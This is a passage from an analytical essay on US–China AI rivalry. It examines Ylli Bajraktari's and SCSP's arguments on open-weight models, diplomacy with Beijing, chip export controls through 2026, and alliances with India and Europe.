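Chinese developers are strongest in this second market. The best open-weight models are now Chinese, though they are some months behind the best closed American ones. *'AI milk tea' a taste of new smart economy* (Cheng, 2026), a March 2026 article in the state-owned China Daily, reported that Chinese open models had made up 17.1 percent of global downloads over the past year, against 15.8 percent for American ones. It was the first time China had come ahead, according to the article, which cited figures from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.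 Downloads do not show that anyone used the models, but some American companies do use Chinese ones.

In October 2025, Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said the company relied heavily on Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, for its customer service assistant. He described Qwen as good, fast and cheap.

Choices like Airbnb's resemble what Bajraktari describes in 5G, and they lend some support to his argument about cheap Chinese technology. But the comparison with Huawei has limits, because a company can run an open-weight model on its own computers, keep its copy whatever the developer does next, and usually replace the model more easily than a phone network can replace its antennas. The supply may not last either. In *The Looming Closure of China’s AI Frontier*, Fedasiuk (2026) expects China's most powerful models not to remain free to download.

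Two years earlier, SCSP's staff had described open-source technology as "a competitive advantage of the U.S. innovation ecosystem". They rightly expected open models to stay behind the best closed ones, and saw that many users would accept a weaker model in return for more freedom. By late 2026, Chinese companies had gained the most from this trade-off. SCSP's report of October 2026, *The Open Frontier*, is subtitled *How America Wins the AI Diffusion Race*. The subtitle is closer to Jeffrey Ding's concern with the spread of technology than to a race for AGI.

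### Whether such reports create a cold war

Thompson, Nitze's grandson, raised an old criticism of NSC-68, that it helped create the Cold War it described. He asked whether the new report's aggressive stance might likewise cause a harmful split with China. Zoë Baird, who had just left a senior post at the Commerce Department, answered first. She said that the choice was not binary, and that the United States had to build up its own strengths as well as address China's interests.

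Bajraktari added that American actions were not "happening in a vacuum". He said China had been clear about its ambitions since about 2016, and the United States had only corrected its course. He had made a similar argument at the Aspen Security Forum in 2023, saying that American officials had realised around 2015 and 2016 that China was not turning out as they had hoped.

This answers who started the rivalry, which was not quite what Thompson had asked. Even if China moved first, an American response can make the rivalry worse, and each government can then use the other's latest step to justify its own. The history of NSC-68 supports Bajraktari better than his reply did, because that paper had little effect until the Korean War. SCSP's report may likewise have reinforced the rivalry, but it did not create it, since American policy towards China had hardened by 2017, seven years before the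 report. *Eric Schmidt's blueprint for US technology strategy* also suggests that mainstream discussion in Washington was already moving in this direction.

### Talks with Beijing

Thompson also noted that his grandfather later spent much of his career negotiating arms agreements with the Soviet Union. He asked whether Washington had a similar channel to Beijing in case something frightening happened in AI. Bajraktari said he didn't "see a clear objective" for such conversations. He argued that China had broken its promises on hacking and intellectual property, and that it stole as much from the United States each year as Virginia's economy produces. He also said the US government could not easily speak for the private companies that develop American AI, and that China had disclosed nothing like the Pentagon's published principles for using AI.

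The complaint about broken promises has some basis. In 2015 Xi and President Obama agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets to help its companies, and by late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking it. The point about private companies is weaker. Baird had told the same audience how the Biden administration got voluntary commitments from American AI developers and took them to the G7, which turned them into a code of conduct. China's secrecy about military AI could also be a reason to talk, as Soviet secrecy about missiles was.

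In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement was a statement with no means of verification, but it shows that the two governments could identify a specific danger that both wanted to avoid.

Singer (2026), in *The U.S. and China Don’t Need an AI Grand Bargain*, argues for limited cooperation of this kind. He thinks full treaties are too ambitious while the two countries disagree about the most serious risks, but that doing nothing would be worse, because a model that helped terrorists would be dangerous whether it came from San Francisco or Hangzhou. Limited cooperation meets Bajraktari's demand for a clear objective and does not require either side to trust the other. Sullivan gave a broader reason to cooperate when he warned at Harvard of a "race to the bottom" in which each country is so intent on winning that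 neither takes the necessary steps on safety.

President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and in July Xi called for a global effort on AI at a conference in Shanghai. Ng and Chan (2026) reported in *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* that Xi also repeated China's objection to "overstretching" national security concerns. Some American analysts distrust such appeals. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) treat them in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* as part of a campaign that could weaken America's position. In August, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* that AI might come up at a summit between Trump and Xi expected on 24 September.

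Ten days before that date, *Kina odbacuje tvrdnje o „malicioznoj konkurenciji" sa SAD-om* (2026), a report by the Bosnian broadcaster Federalna, showed that experts were divided. Chang Jun Yan of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore thought an agreement to slow AI development was almost impossible, because AI is part of each country's core security interests. Kenton Thibaut of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, saw strong signals that the two governments understood the risks of the most advanced systems in similar ways. In early October, Sullivan said that China was not yet ready for an agreement on "pacing the frontier", but he did not believe the two countries would get through this period without some form of diplomacy.

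## Export controls and alliances of democracies

Bajraktari says China tends to copy a technology and then undersell its inventor. If so, the United States has a reason to delay the copying, and Bajraktari relies on export controls to do it. In June 2024 he told the Council on Foreign Relations that Washington had corrected its course on China by protecting its most advanced technology, mainly semiconductors, with export controls and by investing to bring production home. He expected China to keep investing "despite all our policies", but thought the policies would give Americans "some space to run faster".

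Export controls work only if they hold China back for some years and Americans use those years to invent and adopt more. The controls help only with the first condition. A country that restricts its exports but neglects its own research and factories only delays losing its lead.

On the Washington AI Network podcast three months earlier, Bajraktari called the Commerce Department "the centerpiece in competition against China" because it both funds chip factories and licenses exports. He said the department had not played a huge role against the Soviet Union, but this understates its part in the Cold War. It licensed American exports to the Soviet bloc, and Washington coordinated its restrictions with allies through CoCom, a Paris-based committee that is a close precedent for the joint controls he now wants.

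Bajraktari seems willing to apply controls to AI models as well as chips. At the Council, Thompson asked what would stop Elon Musk from giving China a powerful model in return for help with his car business. Bajraktari pointed to export controls and President Biden's executive order on AI. He would not call them sufficient, because regulation had not caught up with the technology.

### The fusion case

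Thompson then gave Bajraktari a harder case, asking whether he would put export controls on a fusion breakthrough made by a Californian company. Fusion could supply large amounts of power without carbon emissions. The technology would help American data centres, but it would also help China cut its emissions and run its AI.

Bajraktari said the existing controls covered only certain advanced chips with military uses. He said most of these technologies also have civilian uses, so officials ask what the buyer wants the technology for and who the end user is. Thompson replied that fusion would power all of China's AI, including some with military uses. Bajraktari called the question hypothetical. When Thompson pressed him, he did not answer yes or no, but said the answer would depend on the wider situation at the time, including China's ambitions towards Taiwan and its ties with Russia, North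 Korea and Iran.

His end-use test works when officials can trace a product to a buyer and a purpose. They can then refuse a component to a naval laboratory but allow it for a hospital. The test does not help much with fusion, because nobody can tell which power station supplies the electricity for a military AI model.

Bajraktari's own view of China also makes the question about end users less useful. He told the Council that the Chinese Communist Party can tell private companies what to do. If so, every Chinese buyer is a possible military supplier, and the test cannot distinguish between them. The test would be more useful if, as Kennedy found, Chinese companies and the military distrust each other.

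The decision then depends on the geopolitical context, which can support either answer. Bajraktari did not say how large a cut in emissions would outweigh a given military risk, or what China would have to do for Washington to lift a control.

His idea of buying time suggests an answer he did not give. A control slows a rival most when it withholds something the rival is short of. David Feith, a former Trump administration official who was arguing for tighter chip controls, told the Senate Banking Committee that China has "enormous energy resources" but much weaker AI chips than the United States (Feith 2026). Withholding fusion would therefore do little to slow Chinese AI, and the world would lose a large cut in emissions. Americans are shorter of power than of chips, so they would gain from fusion even if China had it too.

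In *To win the fusion race, the US must partner up*, Bajraktari proposed that Washington and London build an "allied fusion ecosystem" and set the global standards for it. Sharing fusion technology with Britain is compatible with either answer to Thompson's question.

### Chip policy from 2022 to 2026

On 7 October 2022, the Biden administration began restricting sales to China of advanced chips, some computers containing them, and the equipment for making them, as described in CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*. Jake Sullivan had said the month before that the United States needed "as large a lead as possible" in technologies such as AI, according to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*. The administration tightened the rules on both chips and equipment on 17 October 2023, as Henshall (2023) reported in *What to Know About U.S. Curbs on AI Chip Exports to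 China*.

In January 2025, just before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule would have put restrictions and licensing requirements on AI chip exports to all but 18 close allies, according to ITIF's *Export Controls Should Advance US Semiconductor Leadership* (2025). The Trump administration dropped it shortly before it was due to take effect on 15 May.

President Trump's policy on sales to China changed several times. In April 2025 his administration blocked sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to stay within the earlier limits. It allowed them again in July, as Kurtenbach (2025) reported in *Nvidia gets $5.5 billion carve-out from Trump to sell AI chips*. In August it took a 15 percent share of the revenue. Jennifer Lind, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, told Fortune (2025) that "political whim" was replacing careful judgement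 about Chinese military power. The revenue share was unrelated to the end use or end user, which Bajraktari had said officials consider.

On 8 December 2025 Trump approved sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip, to China in return for 25 percent of the proceeds (Caixin Global, *Nvidia Welcomes US Nod to Sell H200 AI Chips in China*, 2025). According to ETO's *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, the administration defended this as "strategic obsolescence", in which China would get chips two product generations old while Americans kept the newest. The Commerce Department's rule followed on 13 January 2026. TrendForce, citing Reuters, reported that the rule requires Chinese buyers to prove they will not use the chips for military purposes, which comes close to Bajraktari's test.

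On 31 May 2026 the Commerce Department confirmed that exporters need a licence to sell advanced AI chips to firms with Chinese parent companies, even if those firms are outside China, according to *US moves to close potential AI chip sales loophole* (2026).

The November 2026 rule went further. It took effect on 19 November, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, describes it as closing the loophole through which Chinese developers had been renting American chips in overseas data centres. The rule also added licence requirements for five countries, mostly in Southeast Asia, from which chips are especially likely to reach China.

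No statement by Bajraktari on the H20, the H200 or the Diffusion Rule has been found, so it is unclear which of these decisions he supports. SCSP's positions may not reflect his views, since its staff may have written them without him.

### Whether the controls buy time

Supporters of the controls say compute is what China lacks most. Feith called it "likely to be" the decisive factor and said China's best chips were falling further behind, partly because of the controls. Alan Estevez, who ran export controls under Biden, said in *Alan Estevez on Why Export Controls Work* (The Wire China) that officials had not expected a huge gap but wanted to keep it as big as they could. He thought the Huawei chips DeepSeek had started using were better suited to running models than to training them. Democratic senators quoted by DW said DeepSeek had called its lack of advanced American chips its biggest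 challenge.

Critics reply that the controls cost American companies money and push China to make its own chips. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called them "a failure" (Dyos, 2025, *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips*). Nvidia had written down $5.5 billion of inventory after the H20 decision, and its share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 to 50 percent since Biden took office. ITIF's *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* (2025) supports keeping advanced AI technology from the Chinese military but calls the loss of the whole Chinese market "a cure worse than the disease".

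Lost revenue matters to Bajraktari's argument because companies fund research from their revenue. But the write-down was only about 4 percent of Nvidia's $130 billion revenue in the previous financial year, and demand elsewhere was growing fast. American makers of chipmaking equipment are probably more exposed. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* warns that the controls will "cripple" them, and cites an April 2024 study by the New York Fed, part of the US central bank, that found significant domestic costs.

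Beijing's response to the H200 offers some evidence on the claim about self-reliance. In spring 2026 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the Chinese government had not let companies buy the chip because it wanted them to invest in domestic industry, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Secretary says Nvidia still hasn't sold any H200 AI GPUs*. TechRepublic's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled* (2026) reported that by mid-May Washington had licensed about ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba and Tencent, but Nvidia had shipped nothing. Each buyer could have taken up to 75,000 chips. Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce official, later told Congress that exports had begun but were "minimal", according to Benzinga's *Nvidia Starts H200 AI Chip Shipments to China*.

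This episode counts against the hope that selling older chips will keep Chinese companies dependent on American ones. Tang and Tran (2026) had already judged in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that H200 sales would temporarily ease China's chip shortage without changing its push to make its own chips. The episode also suggests that lifting the controls now would not stop that push. But Beijing may have learned from earlier controls not to rely on American supplies, so the episode cannot show what China would have done without those controls.

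China also has leverage because it dominates the processing of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons. In October 2025 Beijing announced sweeping new licensing requirements for their export. After Trump and Xi met at the end of that month, China suspended the requirements for a year, and Washington did the same with a rule that would have extended its restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. American controls can therefore provoke retaliation that takes away some of the time the United States hoped to gain. Rhodium expects fear of retaliation to keep Washington from committing fully to either looser or tighter controls.

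The evidence closest to Bajraktari's claim is Rhodium's estimate of how many times more compute the United States would have than Chinese firms in 2030:

| | China's chip production grows slowly | China's chip production grows fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Looser policy, with Chinese firms renting from American cloud companies** | 5 times | 3 times |
| **Strict enforcement, with no H200 sales** | 17 times | 5 times |

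In this model, strict controls widen the gap in both cases, but by much less if Chinese factories do well. Both projections assume that Washington stops smuggling and unregulated renting. According to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), any single control is unlikely to hold because the grey market is growing faster than enforcement.

Converting a ratio of chips into months or years of lead in models also requires further assumptions, and Bajraktari gave the Council no estimate of how much delay he expected the controls to cause.

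The value of the time gained through export controls depends on when AI becomes most powerful. According to the International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE), a chip shortage now could keep China from using transformative AI widely if it arrives within two or three years, but if it takes much longer, China may have its own chip industry by then. Bajraktari focuses on the years to 2030, so he has a better case for controls than someone with a longer timeline would.

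None of this evidence shows that Americans have advanced faster because of the controls. American companies were ahead before October 2022 and might have stayed ahead without them. The controls also do little to limit the spread of Chinese models. Bresnick (2026) points out in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American chips and cloud services run these models. Since anyone can run an open-weight model, limits on renting chips to Chinese companies would not stop an American or Brazilian company from offering a Chinese one.

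### Democracies and the "axis of disruptors"

Bajraktari does not think the United States can compete with China alone. When a member of the Council audience asked about Europe, he said the contest was between democracies and autocracies, not only between the United States and China. He included Europe, India, South Korea, Singapore and Japan on the democratic side. On the other side is what his staff's report calls the "axis of disruptors".

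He explained the axis on the Washington AI Network podcast. Russia and China had declared a friendship without limits just before the invasion of Ukraine, Iran was supplying Russia with Shahed drones, and North Korea was helping too. He thought China and Russia complemented each other because China was strong in manufacturing and Russia had many skilled people. Nearly all his examples come from the war in Ukraine. They show that the four countries help each other with weapons and supplies, but not that they work together on AI, where China has much more to offer than the others.

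American policy also does not closely follow the line between democracies and autocracies. Singapore, which is not a full democracy by most rankings, is home to Megaspeed. Washington blacklisted Megaspeed in November 2026 after investigating whether it supplied American compute to Chinese customers. In January 2026, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, both monarchies, were admitted to Pax Silica, a US-led group of countries that aims to secure supplies of chips, minerals and AI infrastructure. Washington has chosen partners for what they can supply or pay for, and this is easier to justify as a way to secure chips than as a defence of shared values.

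Joint export controls need only a few partners. Bajraktari told the Council that the United States had to harmonise its policy with "the Dutch, the Japanese, and the Koreans". The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Japanese companies make other essential equipment and materials, and South Korean companies make much of the memory that AI chips use. If companies in these countries kept selling what American companies could not, they would take the business and China would lose little.

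Allies' laws make it difficult but not impossible for them to follow US export controls. A paper republished by The Republic of Agora (2025) found that many allies have no equivalent of two important American tools, the blacklist of foreign companies and the rule that extends US controls to some goods made abroad. But most allies can restrict advanced chips and equipment in some way, so whether they follow Washington depends on their governments' willingness as well as their legal powers.

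Bajraktari suggested that democracies go beyond joint restrictions and build shared AI clusters, with some countries contributing solar or fusion power and others hydropower. All of them would use the resulting algorithms and data. He called this comparative advantage, the principle that each country should specialise in what it can produce while giving up the least of other goods. Specialising would save money, but it would also make members dependent on one another. For example, a country that stopped building its own models would have to trust the Americans to keep supplying theirs.

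### India and the poorer countries

India is the partner he has written about most fully. He and Dhruva Jaishankar, who heads ORF America, a think tank on U.S.-India relations, called India "not a junior partner but a strategic multiplier" in *A U.S.-India Partnership for the AI Age*, a column published on 1 May 2026 (Bajraktari and Jaishankar, 2026). They argued that the United States has the best models and chips, while India has data from almost 1.5 billion people, places to test AI in farming and health care, and an AI workforce that they expected to exceed 1.25 million by 2027.

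Bajraktari and Jaishankar named four priorities: joint AI applications, secure infrastructure and supply chains, easier movement of skilled workers, and closer alignment of technical standards, intellectual property rights and cybersecurity policy. They admitted that anti-immigrant feeling would make it hard to ease the movement of workers. They also wanted the two governments to go beyond talking about shared values and build shared infrastructure, which is more practical than talk of democracies against autocracies.

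Their organisations, SCSP and ORF America, had already produced the *U.S.–India AI and Emerging Technology Compact*, which came out of four days of meetings with more than 120 experts. The report used the phrase "strategic multiplier" for cooperation that would strengthen both countries, whereas the column used it to describe India's value to the United States. An Indian government that cares about its autonomy would probably prefer the report's use of the phrase.

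The column also warns against a world built on China's "proprietary technology stack". "Proprietary" is a strange description in 2026, when the best open-weight models are Chinese and the leading American ones are closed. Bajraktari told the Council in 2024 that people he met in India were counting on open-source models for much of their progress, and if they still are, the best ones available to them may come from China.

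He also wants to offer poorer countries an alternative. He told the Council that China had for years gone to them with heavily subsidised technology, and that the United States and its allies could now "give them the choice". He conceded that the United States had no 5G offer without Scandinavian or Japanese partners. He did not say who would pay to match Chinese prices, which is a large gap in the plan. Krejsa, Costello and Benich (2026), in *America Lost the 5G Race*, argue that "good enough, cheap enough" Chinese products could win these markets again in AI.

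### Doubts about American reliability

Another member of the Council audience recalled that when President Biden told allies America was back, they asked how long that would last. Bajraktari answered that competition with China over technology had bipartisan support and would continue beyond the election. Zoë Baird, the former Commerce official on the panel, thought the picture was "a little more complicated than that".

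He was right that the competition would continue. But partners also need to know which chips and models they can buy next year, and on this point Baird's caution has proved better founded. The Diffusion Rule put India in its second tier, according to ORF America's *Trump's Reversal on AI Diffusion Controls Raises New Questions*, and the Trump administration withdrew the rule four months later without a replacement. Tariffs then damaged relations with India during 2025. Such damage can be repaired. India joined Pax Silica in February 2026, and Raja Mohan (2026), in *India and the United States*, saw this as helping to renew the two countries' cooperation on technology.

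In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to curb foreign access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which were unavailable until 1 July. Jacob Helberg, the American official behind Pax Silica, defended the curbs as a way to keep infrastructure safe, according to The Star (2026), a Malaysian newspaper. In Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026), Saif Khan, a former adviser to the commerce secretary, expected much of the world to prefer Chinese open-weight models "at least on the margin" as a result. Export controls that protect an American lead can therefore also drive away the partners Bajraktari wants.

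Some European leaders talk of reducing their dependence on the United States. CEPA's *On Tech, the West Drifts Apart While China Sprints Ahead* argues that this would only lead Europe towards Beijing, because Europe has no workable alternatives of its own. It adds that replacing everything America provides in technology, defence and services would cost trillions and take decades. The lack of alternatives may keep Europeans buying American products for now, but it gives them no reason to trust that the supply is reliable.

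### European rules and a Chinese-led organisation

Bajraktari acknowledged that Europeans weigh innovation and regulation differently, but said much more unites the democracies than divides them. He is probably right about export controls. The Dutch government restricted sales of ASML's machines while the European Union was writing its AI Act, and neither policy interfered with the other.

European regulation is a problem for Bajraktari's claim that whoever builds a technology sets its rules. The EU has few leading AI companies, yet foreign developers must follow its AI Act to sell there. A large market can give a government influence over rules even without a technical lead. The democracies may also end up with separate American and European rules while asking other countries to adopt a common model.

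China is trying to influence AI rules through its own institution. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, warning that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. China founded the organisation in July 2026. Beijing is courting poorer countries in particular, without asking them to side with democracies or autocracies.

The Chinese organisation partly supports Bajraktari's argument, because China clearly wants a say in how the world governs AI. But it also challenges his account of the contest. A government can join the organisation, rent American computing power and run a Chinese open-weight model at the same time, and many have little reason to choose one side. The organisation is only a few months old, and its influence will depend on whether it gives members computing power, training or standards that they actually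 use.
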